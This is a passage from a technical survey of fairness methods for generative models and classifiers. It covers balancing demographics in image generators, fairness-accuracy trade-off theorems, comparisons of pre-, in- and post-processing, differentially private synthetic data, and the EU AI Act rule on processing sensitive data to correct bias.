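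Choi and colleagues tried this on CelebA with those proportions, using reference sets that ranged from a tenth of the size of the large set to the same size. They measured the distance between the group shares in the output and in the reference set. Weighting reduced this distance by 49.3% on average compared with treating all images equally. The reduction was 23.9% with 80% women in the large set, and 32.5% with four groups defined by sex and whether the person had black hair. Training on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces.

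Image quality fell slightly, and Choi and colleagues warn that variety within the rarer group may fall because the model learns that group from few examples. The classifier also responds to every difference between the collections. If the reference photographs came from a studio, the weights would be higher for studio backgrounds as well as for men.

### Errors in guessing S from a face

Generated faces carry no record of S, so researchers usually count groups with another classifier. Teo and colleagues checked such counts against thousands of generated images that people had labelled by hand. If p is the true share of women, and the classifier recognises women with probability a and men with probability b, the expected measured share is

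p̂ = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

For one GAN, the true share was 0.642. A classifier with a = 0.947 and b = 0.983 measured 0.610, a relative error of 5%, even though it labels about 97% of images correctly. Solving the equation for p gives (0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 0.638, which is close to the true share.

Teo and colleagues say this casts doubt on earlier results, including those of Choi and colleagues, whose gain they put at 2.35% on their own scale. The doubt is weaker than it looks, because if the classifier makes the same errors on two generators' images, those errors shrink the measured difference between the generators by a constant factor, here 0.93, and cannot create a difference where none exists. The error rates may differ, though, if one generator draws men less realistically. Classifier errors also affect claims of exact balance, since a measured 50% would mean a true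 share of about 52%.

The wording of the prompt matters more than any of this. In hand-labelled pictures from Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, women made up 19% of the faces for the prompt "an individual", 23% for "one person" and 55% for "a person".

### Steering a text-to-image model

*Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) changes the images Stable Diffusion generates without retraining it. A lookup table lists prompts that need correction, such as those mentioning firefighters. For each image, the program randomly chooses whether to steer towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse, with probabilities set by the user. It steers every denoising step using an extra guidance term like the one in FairTabDDPM.

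They first compared the model's pictures of 150 occupations with images of the same occupations in its training data. The model's pictures were further from an even split between men and women than the training images for 56% of occupations, about as far for 22%, and closer for 22%. With steering at 50%, the median share of women came within four percentage points of one half, both for occupations that had leaned male and for those that had leaned female. Individual occupations still varied, and "dishwasher" was hard to correct because the model often drew the machine.

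*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) changes the model itself, so users need no lookup table. The model generates a batch of images, and a classifier estimates each person's group. The program then finds the smallest set of changes that would give the batch the target proportions. If nine of ten doctors are men and the target is an even split, it roughly selects the four men who look least clearly male and trains the model to draw women in their place. Other terms in the loss keep the rest of each image similar and the faces realistic.

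They trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. The gaps below are average differences between the groups' shares, so a gender gap of 0.16 corresponds to a split of 58 to 42.

| Model | Gender gap | Race gap | Share of older people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 20.2% |
| Balanced for gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 14.7% |
| Also aimed at 25% older people | 0.15 | 0.09 | 24.8% |

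Balancing some attributes can unbalance others. Correcting gender and race made older people rarer in the images until Shen and colleagues set a separate target for age. Correcting race alone widened the gender gap to 0.74. The gains were smaller on 40 freely worded prompts, where the gender gap was 0.32 and the race gap was 0.30 after training.

Using a classifier in training can also produce images that people would classify differently. When Shen and colleagues adjusted the network that generates the image, it sometimes produced faces that the classifier labeled as one gender and people saw as the other. They recommend adjusting the part that interprets the prompt instead, which makes such mismatches less likely.

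### Methods and measurements from 2025 and 2026

Most recent methods again avoid retraining. *FairImagen* (2025) edits the numerical encoding of the prompt, which moderately reduces image quality and fidelity to the prompt. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) adjusts the encoding while the model removes noise. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) acts inside the layers that connect text to image, and leaves a prompt alone if it already specifies the attribute. Its reported reductions in the average parity gap are up to 87% across four models.

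A set of images can be balanced overall without any single image being mixed, as when half show only women and half show only men. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, found that steering a whole scene at once tends to make the people in it alike. Their method locates each person during generation and steers each one separately. On two newer models, FLUX.1-Dev and SD3.5-Large, it produced mixed groups with image quality close to the original.

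Newer models are not necessarily more balanced by default. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares 8,000 images from four generations of Stable Diffusion with US workforce figures. Women were under-represented in the images by 20 to 46 percentage points on average. Women are 48% of US scientists, but between 82% and 99% of the pictured scientists were men. An exploratory test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five occupations suggested slightly less bias. All the image counts come from an automatic face classifier.

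A larger audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), covers 27 systems, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. But the prompts for 30,240 of its 51,300 images specify sex and ethnicity or nationality, so those images can show how a system draws each group but not which groups it draws by default.

### When balance is wrong, and who decides

Instructing an image generator to vary race can make its pictures of historical groups, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States, factually wrong. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this with 756 records of who took part in historical events, using answers from Wikipedia. Without a diversity instruction, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 showed an average of 1.3 too many racial groups per image, out of seven possible. Asking for people "from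 diverse racial groups" raised the excess to 2.0 and lowered accuracy about which groups were present from 64.9% to 56.6%.

Some of the original excess may come from errors by the face classifier. Shen and colleagues had merged similar racial categories into four because classifiers confused them. Classifier error is less likely to explain the increase, since the same classifier labeled both sets of images.

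Wan and colleagues then had a language model look up who was present at the historical event and add this to the prompt. Accuracy rose to 68.6%, higher than without a request for diversity, and the excess fell to 1.0. A rule like EquiSteer's, which exempts prompts that specify the attribute, might miss such cases because the name of a historical event seldom includes race.

No fact determines what an unnamed doctor in a picture should look like, and most methods leave the choice of target distribution to someone else. *FairGen* (2025) states that defining a fair distribution is outside its scope. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) demonstrates a split of 70% men and 30% women as well as an even one. Friedrich and colleagues note that a user might want to match a country's workforce, or deliberately over-represent a group in advertisements to draw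 attention to discrimination. The same control would let a malicious user make stereotypes worse.

*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) lets the user choose equal shares, US or global proportions, or a distribution of their own. A language model then rewrites the prompt into versions that match the choice. The designers still decide for users who express no preference, because the "demographically neutral" setting gives every group an equal share unless the user changes it.

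## What fairness costs in accuracy

An image generator can target any mix of people because no recorded outcome contradicts that mix, but a classifier for hiring or lending has to match past decisions. If those decisions favoured one group, a classifier that accepts both groups at the same rate must depart from some of them.

### A lower limit on errors

In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) use only each group's base rate, the share of its members with the positive outcome, to calculate how much disagreement is unavoidable. The base rates in the hiring file are 0.50 for men and 0.20 for women.

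Suppose a classifier accepts the same share, r, of both groups. Each mistake changes the number of people accepted by one, so the classifier must be wrong about at least |0.50 − r| of the men and |r − 0.20| of the women. Therefore

men's error rate + women's error rate ≥ |0.50 − r| + |r − 0.20| ≥ 0.30.

The last step holds for every r because the distances from r to 0.50 and from r to 0.20 always add up to at least 0.30. In general, under demographic parity the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in their base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of at least half that difference, which is 0.15 here.

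A remaining parity gap lowers the limit by the same amount, so with a gap of 0.10 the errors could add up to as low as 0.20. The same limit applies to any classifier that uses encodings whose total variation distance between men and women is 0.10.

The limit only weakly constrains overall accuracy when one group is small. In Zhao and Gordon's version of the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, so the limit is 0.197. Women make up about a third of the records, so a classifier that made all its mistakes on women could reach parity with an overall error of only 0.064.

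Real classifiers already make many more mistakes than that. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on the Adult data with an adversary that predicted sex from the network's last hidden layer. They varied the adversary's weight. The last row of the table is calculated from the base rates.

| Classifier | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
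| Weight 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| Weight 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| Weight 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |
| "Low income" for everyone | 0.246 | 0.423 | 0 |

The ordinary network's errors already exceeded 0.197, so the theorem alone did not imply any further loss of accuracy. With a weight of 5, the gap fell by more than four fifths and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 percentage points and barely changed the gap.

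### Why parity costs more in some datasets

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, work out which decisions the most accurate classifier would change to reduce the gap. If mistaken acceptances and mistaken rejections count equally, and men are the favoured group, it accepts a person when

P(Y = 1 | x) > 0.5 + λ × (P(man | x) − 0.5),

where λ, like FairGAN's, sets how much fairness counts. With λ = 0.2, someone whose features clearly indicate a man needs a 60% chance of the positive outcome, and someone whose features clearly indicate a woman needs 40%.

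The loss in accuracy depends on how clear-cut the changed decisions were. Rejecting a person with a 55% chance of the positive outcome adds 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 mistakes on average, while rejecting one with a 95% chance adds 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Parity therefore reduces accuracy a lot when the features that predict the outcome also predict S, because the classifier then has to change clear-cut decisions. The loss is small when S is hard to predict or when the changed decisions were borderline.

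Menon and Williamson illustrate the trade-off with a feature x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome is positive when x is above 0, and the favoured group is everyone with x above some threshold t. If t is 0, the outcome and group membership coincide, so a perfect classifier has a parity gap of 1, and no classifier that satisfies parity can do better than a coin toss. If t is 0.5, everyone in the favoured group and a third of the others have the positive outcome. The perfect classifier's gap is then 0.67, and a user who can tolerate that gap loses no accuracy. They also prove that the curve of lost accuracy against the permitted gap is convex, so each further reduction in the gap loses at least as much accuracy as an equal reduction before it.

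A newer bound includes error rates as well as acceptance rates. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that for a yes-or-no decision

parity gap + ρ ≥ (difference in base rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Here ρ is the larger of the two gaps that must be zero under equalised odds, and the last bracket measures how well the decision separates positive from negative people. Suppose a classifier accepts 80% of suitable and 20% of unsuitable applicants in both groups of the hiring file. It satisfies equalised odds, so ρ is 0, and its parity gap is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The classifier can reduce that gap only by separating suitable from unsuitable people less well or by treating equally suitable men and women differently.

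Matsui Smola and Smola then trained three older kinds of fair encoder (adversarial, variational and prototype-based) on Adult, COMPAS and Californian income data. Most classifiers built on the encodings were well below the limit, so they lost more predictive power than was mathematically necessary. A simpler rule, which draws a separate random cut-off for each group, followed the limit closely over part of the range. But that rule can be applied only when each applicant's group is known, and some encoders don't need that information.

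### Accuracy against corrected outcomes

All of these limits assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. If the managers in the hiring example rejected 30 suitable women, a classifier that accepts exactly the suitable people has error rates, measured against the records, of 0 for men and 0.30 for women, the smallest total that Zhao and Gordon's theorem allows. But the base rates of actual suitability are then equal, so parity need not reduce accuracy measured against actual suitability.

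Testing this requires a dataset with known true outcomes. Van Breugel and colleagues made one from 379 credit applications. They chose one ethnic group at random and changed some of its approvals to refusals. They then trained generators on the altered records, trained a classifier on each generator's output, and scored each classifier against the original approvals. The table gives the AUC for the disadvantaged group, averaged over ten runs.

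| Training data | AUC on original outcomes | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.713 | 0.511 |
| DECAF, unawareness | 0.877 | 0.099 |
| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.875 | 0.011 |
| ADS-GAN, an ordinary generator | 0.708 | 0.506 |
| ADS-GAN, ethnicity deleted | 0.827 | 0.413 |

On the credit data, cutting arrows from the causal graph raised AUC by about 0.16 and nearly closed the gap. Such cuts had lowered AUC on the Adult data, where van Breugel and colleagues could score predictions only against recorded incomes. The credit result shows that a fairness method can improve predictions when the training outcomes are wrong. The test was favourable, though, because the method removes the one arrow that carried the added bias. The original approvals were also a lender's decisions. Deleting the ethnicity column achieved much of the gain in AUC but left most of the gap.

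### Does the trade-off disappear?

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) argue in *Unlocking Fairness* that the usual trade-off comes from an inconsistency in how researchers treat biased outcomes, which they blame for unfair models but still use to measure accuracy.

They simulated a version of the COMPAS data in which the true outcomes did not depend on S, then added bias to the outcomes used for training. They trained classifiers with varying degrees of pressure to equalize acceptance rates. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored on the biased outcomes but more accurate when scored on the true ones.

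The simulation may seem circular, since it assumes that the groups are equal and then rewards classifiers that treat them equally. Wick and colleagues reply that the assumption makes a gain in accuracy possible but does not guarantee it, because a random classifier is also fair. They accept that enforcing parity could reduce accuracy if the groups really differ.

The kind of bias matters too. *How to be fair?* (2024), a later analysis of their results, separates biased outcomes from biased selection of records. It concludes that reweighing corrects biased selection but not biased outcomes, which agrees with reweighing's failure in the hiring example when managers had rejected suitable women.

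The benchmark *ABCFair* (2024) adds evidence from a real school performance dataset that has both a biased and an unbiased label for each pupil. Classifiers trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy when scored on those labels, but when they were scored on the unbiased labels, accuracy rose with fairness. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a ranking based on recorded outcomes can put methods in the wrong order.

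Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They assume that the outcomes are correct but the features describe one group less clearly. In their example, exam scores have a standard deviation of 1, and suitable people average 4 in both groups, while unsuitable people average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the other.

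With equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable people, the most accurate cut-offs are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the other. These reject 2.3% of suitable people in the advantaged group and 6.7% in the other. Lowering the second cut-off to 2 gives equal opportunity but raises that group's overall error from 6.7% to 9.1%, because more unsuitable people pass.

Dutta and colleagues prove that there is always an ideal population in which the fair cut-off is also the most accurate one. In this example, it is enough to suppose that unsuitable people in the disadvantaged group average 0 instead of 1. But they note that the ideal population is not unique. Someone can construct one whether or not it resembles reality, so the theorem shows only that fairness and accuracy could agree, not that they do in a particular dataset.

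As a practical remedy, they propose collecting another feature that helps predict the outcome. In the example, they add a second test on which suitable members of the disadvantaged group average 2 and unsuitable members average 1. By the same calculation, the fair rule's error for that group falls from 9.1% to about 7.3%.

### The missing true outcomes

Outside simulations, true outcomes are rarely available. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes two common obstacles. A school may want to measure ability but have only grades, which may be biased. A bank learns whether applicants would repay only if it lends to them. The bank can give more weight to borrowers who resemble the applicants it usually refuses, but if it has very few such borrowers, they will dominate the estimate.

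Another option is to assume how the bias arose. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that someone who was trying to be accurate, but may have been biased, altered an unknown set of fair outcomes. It derives weights that make training on the recorded outcomes equivalent to training on the fair ones. The correction depends on that assumption, which the recorded data cannot confirm.

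If a publisher of fair data attributes a fall in accuracy to bias in the old outcomes, it needs outside evidence, such as a second panel's blind rating of a sample of applications or the later performance of people hired by lottery.

### Small gaps in useless classifiers

A classifier that rejects everyone has a parity gap and an equal opportunity gap of zero, and one that decides by coin toss has the same gaps on average. A classifier that accepts very few people can have only a small parity gap. If it accepts 2% of all applicants and the two groups are equal in size, the parity gap cannot exceed 0.04.

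Synthetic data can accidentally produce classifiers that predict the same outcome for everyone. In their 2026 comparison of ten generators, Golob and colleagues found that one private GAN gave every synthetic person the same outcome in 168 of 360 runs. They acknowledge that including these runs improves the causal GANs' fairness scores in their summary chart.

Deliberately adding randomness can also shrink a gap between groups. Matsui Smola and Smola do this in a proof by keeping the features of a random share of people and replacing everyone else's with a constant. If that share is 40%, every difference between the groups falls to 40% of its former size, and so does the predictive signal.

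A fairness method should keep more accuracy than random dilution, which uses an ordinary classifier for a random share of people and makes the same prediction for everyone else. Xu and Zhang's linear classifier, trained on the real Adult data, had a gap of 0.178 and an accuracy of 0.847. Using it for a random 26% of people and predicting a low income for the rest would reduce the gap to 0.046, the average they got with FairGAN's data. Accuracy would fall to about 0.78, below FairGAN's average of 0.82.

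When one outcome is common, accuracy alone is a poor indicator that a model has lost predictive power. In one of Golob and colleagues' comparisons, every method scored within about a percentage point of a classifier that always predicted the more common outcome, which was right 76% of the time on Adult. AUC is more informative here because such a classifier scores 0.5 however common the outcome is.

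### The scrambled-label test

Golob and colleagues measured how much of the reduction in a gap could be explained by lost accuracy. In a larger study of 11 datasets, they cut arrows in two generators and recorded the AUC a classifier lost. They then took the synthetic data generated without cuts and scrambled its outcome labels until a classifier lost as much AUC. Scrambling isn't designed to improve fairness, so any reduction in the gap it produces comes from the damage to the classifier.

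| Generator | Cut | Share of the cut's gap reduction that scrambling also achieved |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | Demographic parity | 98% |
| TabPFN | Conditional fairness | 82% |
| Causal diffusion | Demographic parity | 96% |
| Causal diffusion | Conditional fairness | 75% |

If an intervention with TabPFN reduced the demographic parity gap by 0.100, scrambling would have reduced it by 0.098 for the same loss of AUC. Conditional fairness did somewhat better, with 18% to 25% of its reduction exceeding the effect of scrambling.

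The cuts may still be useful. The parity gap doesn't measure whether equally qualified people are treated alike, which is the aim of conditional fairness. The test also matches the two datasets on AUC against recorded outcomes, so if those outcomes are biased, some of the apparent loss may come from correcting that bias. In the credit experiment, DECAF's cuts reduced the gap and raised AUC on the original outcomes, which random scrambling would not be expected to do.

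### Reading a fairness table

A smaller gap is good evidence for a method when its AUC is close to the alternative's, as with DECAF's conditional fairness version and FairGAN on the Adult data. When the fairest method also has by far the lowest AUC, as FairDiffuseVQVAE did in its comparison, the table does not show whether the method removed bias specifically or information in general.

A study can settle much of this by reporting a few controls:

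- **Acceptance rates for each group.** These reveal a classifier that accepts almost nobody, and whether a gap closed because women's rate rose or men's fell.
- **A constant classifier.** Its accuracy shows how much the trained classifier has learned.
- **A noise control.** The researchers scramble labels, or replace decisions at random, until AUC matches that of the fairness method, and then compare the gaps.
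- **AUC after the intervention in each run.** Golob and colleagues' main table leaves out runs whose AUC was 0.6 or lower before the cut. That removes failed generators but keeps classifiers that became useless because of the cut.
- **A test with known outcomes.** The researchers add a known bias to the training outcomes and score on the originals, or use a dataset with two sets of labels. They should try more than one kind of bias, since a method that corrects missing records may do nothing about prejudiced decisions.

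## Comparison with simpler methods and the effect of privacy

Most papers on fair generators compare them only with other generators. A bank that only wants fair decisions from its own model can use simpler methods, such as reweighting its records before training or training an ordinary model and adjusting its decisions afterwards.

### Adjusting decisions instead of data

Most classifiers compute a score and accept everyone above a cut-off. Post-processing gives each group its own cut-off, chosen to meet the fairness requirement with as few mistakes as possible. Separate cut-offs may not be enough to achieve equalised odds. Suppose that at the best cut-offs a firm accepts 80% of suitable men, 70% of suitable women and 10% of the unsuitable people in each group. Because the score is less informative about women, the method of Hardt and colleagues makes some of the decisions about men at random,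 which makes those decisions less accurate. If the firm accepts 87% of the men above their cut-off and 1.4% of those below it, it accepts 70% of suitable men and 10% of unsuitable ones, the same as for women.

Many researchers assumed that post-processing must be easy to beat because it is so simple. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this with 11,000 models on US census and medical survey data. They compared post-processing with two pre-processing methods, including Zemel's encoder, and three in-processing methods, but did not include synthetic data.

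Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing in two ways. Researchers usually made it equalise error rates exactly while allowing its rivals a gap, and the rivals often started from a better model. Cruz and Hardt therefore allowed every method the same gap. They also "unprocessed" each fair model by choosing new cut-offs for each group that maximise accuracy and ignore fairness. The result shows how good the model's underlying scores are.

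On each of five census tasks, with race as S, they trained 1,000 models and post-processed the one with the most accurate underlying scores. The post-processed model was at least as accurate as all the others at every permitted gap in error rates. Zemel's encoder could equalise error rates, but it lost much accuracy in doing so. On three of the tasks, however, the model with the most accurate scores had been trained with a fairness method, so such training can still help by producing better scores.

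The result fits a theorem by Hardt and colleagues that post-processing is nearly optimal for equalised odds if the scores are close to the best possible estimates. Modern classifiers probably produce such scores on large tables. The study does not cover demographic parity, images or text.

### Later evidence on post-processing

Researchers still disagree about which stage is best. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes in-processing as typically giving the best trade-off. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) reports that two in-processing methods had better trade-offs than its own pre-processing method.

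In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), an in-processing method reached 83.3% accuracy on the Adult data with a parity gap of 2.4 percentage points, while post-processing for equal error rates reached 80.3% with a gap of 5.8 points. But that version of post-processing is not designed to achieve parity, and the two methods were nearly level on the error-rate measure. The comparison also omits the test Cruz and Hardt recommend, post-processing the in-processing model's own scores. *ABCFair* found a clearer weakness in Cruz and Hardt's software, which performed much worse when the benchmark evaluated its scores instead of its yes-or-no decisions, the only output it optimises.

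Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one post-processing tool to data on crime, lending, health, education and other subjects. The tool narrowed the parity gap in nine of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 0.2, but made it worse in three of the four cases where it had been below 0.05. All five failures with large gaps became improvements when Narla either required a minimum group size or chose the cut-offs on data not used to train the model. Post-processing therefore needs a separate sample with enough people from each group, which an organisation with few minority applicants may not have.

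### Eight corrections for private synthetic data

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) ask when to correct bias if the training data are synthetic and differentially private. They mainly use AIM, a generator that fits a model to noisy counts, and repeat the tests with MST, the similar generator that PreFair modifies. Neither is designed to produce fair data.

They used Adult, COMPAS, census data from Utah and a simulated dataset with known biases. They trained three kinds of classifier at 12 privacy budgets, from 0.05 to 20, with 20 random seeds. They then measured accuracy and fairness on real test records, or on simulated ones for the fourth dataset. The table summarises the results for AIM.

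| Stage | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Reweighing | Steady reduction in the parity gap, some loss of accuracy |
| Pre-processing | Feldman's repair | Little effect |
| Pre-processing | Zemel's encoder | Gaps often near zero, large loss of accuracy |
| In-processing | Exponentiated gradient, which repeatedly changes the cost of each error | Moderate reduction, little loss |
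| In-processing | Grid search over such costs | Almost no effect |
| Post-processing | Reject option, which changes decisions near the cut-off | Large reduction, limited loss |
| Post-processing | Equalised odds | Large reduction, limited loss |
| Post-processing | Calibrated equalised odds, which tries to keep scores meaningful as probabilities | Inconsistent |

To compare the stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined each model's performance and fairness gap into a single distance from a classifier with perfect performance and no gap. The best post-processing method came closer to this ideal than the best pre-processing method in 73% of comparisons and the best in-processing method in 79%. Its average advantage over pre-processing was useful but moderate, at 0.020. For comparison, removing a parity gap of 0.10 from a model with an accuracy of 0.80, without losing any accuracy, would reduce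 the distance by about 0.017.

In the main experiment, Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned post-processing on real records that the privacy guarantee did not cover, which gave it an advantage. When they tuned it on private synthetic records instead, the reject option and equalised odds still did best, although noise had more effect at privacy budgets below 1.

On average, the corrections reduced the equal opportunity gap by 0.119 and the parity gap by 0.088, but the difference in accuracy between the groups grew by 0.020. The choice of generator limited what any correction could achieve. Models trained on MST's data remained much less accurate than fair models trained on real data, even with a large privacy budget.

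### Cutting links inside the generator

Golob and colleagues added their modified versions of MST to this benchmark. These versions exclude certain links between columns before fitting the model. The table gives the parity gap on real people for one kind of classifier, averaged over five seeds. It omits grid search, which had no effect.

| Correction | Adult, epsilon 1 | Adult, epsilon 10 | COMPAS, epsilon 1 | COMPAS, epsilon 10 |
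|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.190 |
| Reweighing | 0.087 | 0.085 | 0.132 | 0.093 |
| Feldman's repair | 0.078 | 0.105 | 0.119 | 0.205 |
| Zemel's encoder | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.028 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.047 | 0.058 | 0.115 | 0.053 |
| Reject option | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| Equalised odds | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Calibrated equalised odds | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.485 | 0.415 |
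| Cut for unawareness | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Cut for conditional fairness | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.111 | 0.155 |
| Cut for demographic parity | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.067 | 0.148 |

On Adult, the cut for demographic parity left a much smaller gap than reweighing and about the same gap as equalised-odds post-processing. Whether the cut or post-processing left the smaller gap depended on the privacy budget. On COMPAS, post-processing was clearly better than the cut, and at epsilon 10 even reweighing beat it. Golob and colleagues suggest that a cut can do little where the private generator has captured few of the links the cut is meant to remove.

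The table does not show how much these methods reduced predictive performance. Accuracy cannot settle this, because every method scored within about a point of always predicting the more common outcome, except Zemel's encoder, which did worse. Golob and colleagues do not report AUC for this test, so some of the small gaps may come from classifiers that had learned almost nothing.

Weak classifiers may also explain why equalised odds did so well on the parity gap, which it does not target. When error rates are equal across groups, the parity gap shrinks as the classifier gets worse at separating people with positive labels from those with negative labels. If the groups' base rates differ by 0.20, and a poor classifier accepts 30% of people with positive labels and 20% of those with negative labels in each group, its parity gap is only 0.02.

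### Who has to cooperate, and when S is needed

Post-processing suits an organisation that controls its own decisions, even if a vendor supplies the model and the organisation sees only the scores. But *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit, explains that these methods usually adjust predictions according to the protected attribute S. The organisation must therefore know S for every new applicant, and the law must allow it to treat the same score differently for different groups.

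A publisher of fair synthetic data needs S only to train and test the generator. The publisher could also relabel or resample a synthetic table before releasing it, so Golob and colleagues go too far when they argue that a cut inside the generator is the only one of these corrections that stays with the data. Differential privacy holds after any later change that does not use the original records, so neither step would weaken the privacy guarantee. Users cannot undo the cut, but they can ignore the table or combine it with their own data.

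### The EU rule on sensitive data

EU data protection law normally forbids organisations to process special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains an exception for finding and correcting bias. The exception originally covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

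The current text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* reproduces, allows such processing only where it is strictly necessary, and sets these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the sensitive data and protects them with up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
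- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

For organisations without the duties of high-risk providers, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article permits these organisations to correct bias but does not require them to.

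The rule therefore gives organisations a legal reason to try synthetic data before using people's real ethnicity. Someone still needs the real values to train a fair generator and to check its effect on real people, but the publisher can delete them afterwards, so this use fits the deletion condition well. Post-processing fits it less well because the organisation needs each new applicant's ethnicity. The article does not specify whether using different cut-offs for different ethnic groups at every decision counts as correcting bias, or whether such cut-offs are lawful under anti-discrimination law.

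The regulation's preamble states that the wider exception keeps the old safeguards. The campaign group EDRi disagrees. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists special-category data among the areas where the amendment "weakens or complicates safeguards".

### Why small groups can lose more

A private generator usually adds noise of the same size to large and small counts. At an epsilon of 0.1, a standard method changes a single count by 10 on average, which is 1% of a group of 1,000 but 20% of a group of 50. A full table needs many counts, and splitting the privacy budget among them makes the noise in each one larger.

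In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) assume that the real data are sound and study, as a fairness problem in its own right, whether synthetic data lose the same amount of usefulness for every group. FairGAN would probably fail this test on the Adult data, since making its records fairer moved the women's records further from the real data than the men's.

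Besides noise, they identify two reasons why a group can lose more. A small sample gives less reliable estimates, and a simple generator may be unable to represent a group whose features are related in more complicated ways. They confirmed both effects in simulations, and the disadvantages added up when the smaller group also had the more complicated data.

They then tested several generators on about 490,000 census records from five US states, with roughly ten white people for every black person. The table gives the distance between pairs of columns in AIM's synthetic data and the same pairs in the real data, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. "Separate models" means one generator for each of the four groups.

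| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, epsilon 1 | 2.86 | 3.03 | 8.60 | 8.80 |
| One model, epsilon 10 | 1.95 | 2.12 | 8.22 | 8.10 |
| One model, no privacy | 3.17 | 3.48 | 12.03 | 11.21 |
| Separate models, epsilon 1 | 2.57 | 2.82 | 8.12 | 8.51 |
| Separate models, epsilon 10 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 4.44 | 4.59 |
| Separate models, no privacy | 1.55 | 1.72 | 2.98 | 3.16 |

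Privacy noise cannot be the main cause of the difference, because the single model represented black people much worse even without it. However, the version without privacy is Andrey and colleagues' adaptation of AIM, so its figures don't isolate the effect of removing noise. Separate models helped a great deal when the privacy budget was large, but at epsilon 1 the noise cancelled most of the benefit.

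Less realistic records did not always lead to worse predictions. With a single AIM model at epsilon 1, an income classifier's AUC was 1.2 points lower for white men and 1.9 points lower for black women than with real training data. With MST, it was about 8 points lower for men and 10 points lower for women of both races. Using separate AIM models increased the drop for black women to 2.7 points at epsilon 1 but reduced it from 1.3 to 0.8 points at epsilon 10. A publisher therefore has to check how well the data work for each group on the intended task.

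### Privacy and the parity gap

These results may seem to contradict Golob and colleagues, who describe privacy and fairness as nearly independent. At privacy budgets of 1, 10 and 1,000, the average parity gap across their six private generators stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 after the conditional fairness cut, and between 0.08 and 0.12 after the demographic parity cut.

But the two papers measure different things. The parity gap compares how often a classifier accepts members of each group. Noise can make the classifier less accurate for a small group without changing how often it accepts that group. Noise can also shrink the gap by hiding real patterns. In the benchmark above, the uncorrected gap on COMPAS was 0.109 at the strict privacy budget and 0.190 at the looser one. Golob and colleagues' result is good evidence that a publisher can combine cuts with privacy, but not that privacy affects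 every group equally.

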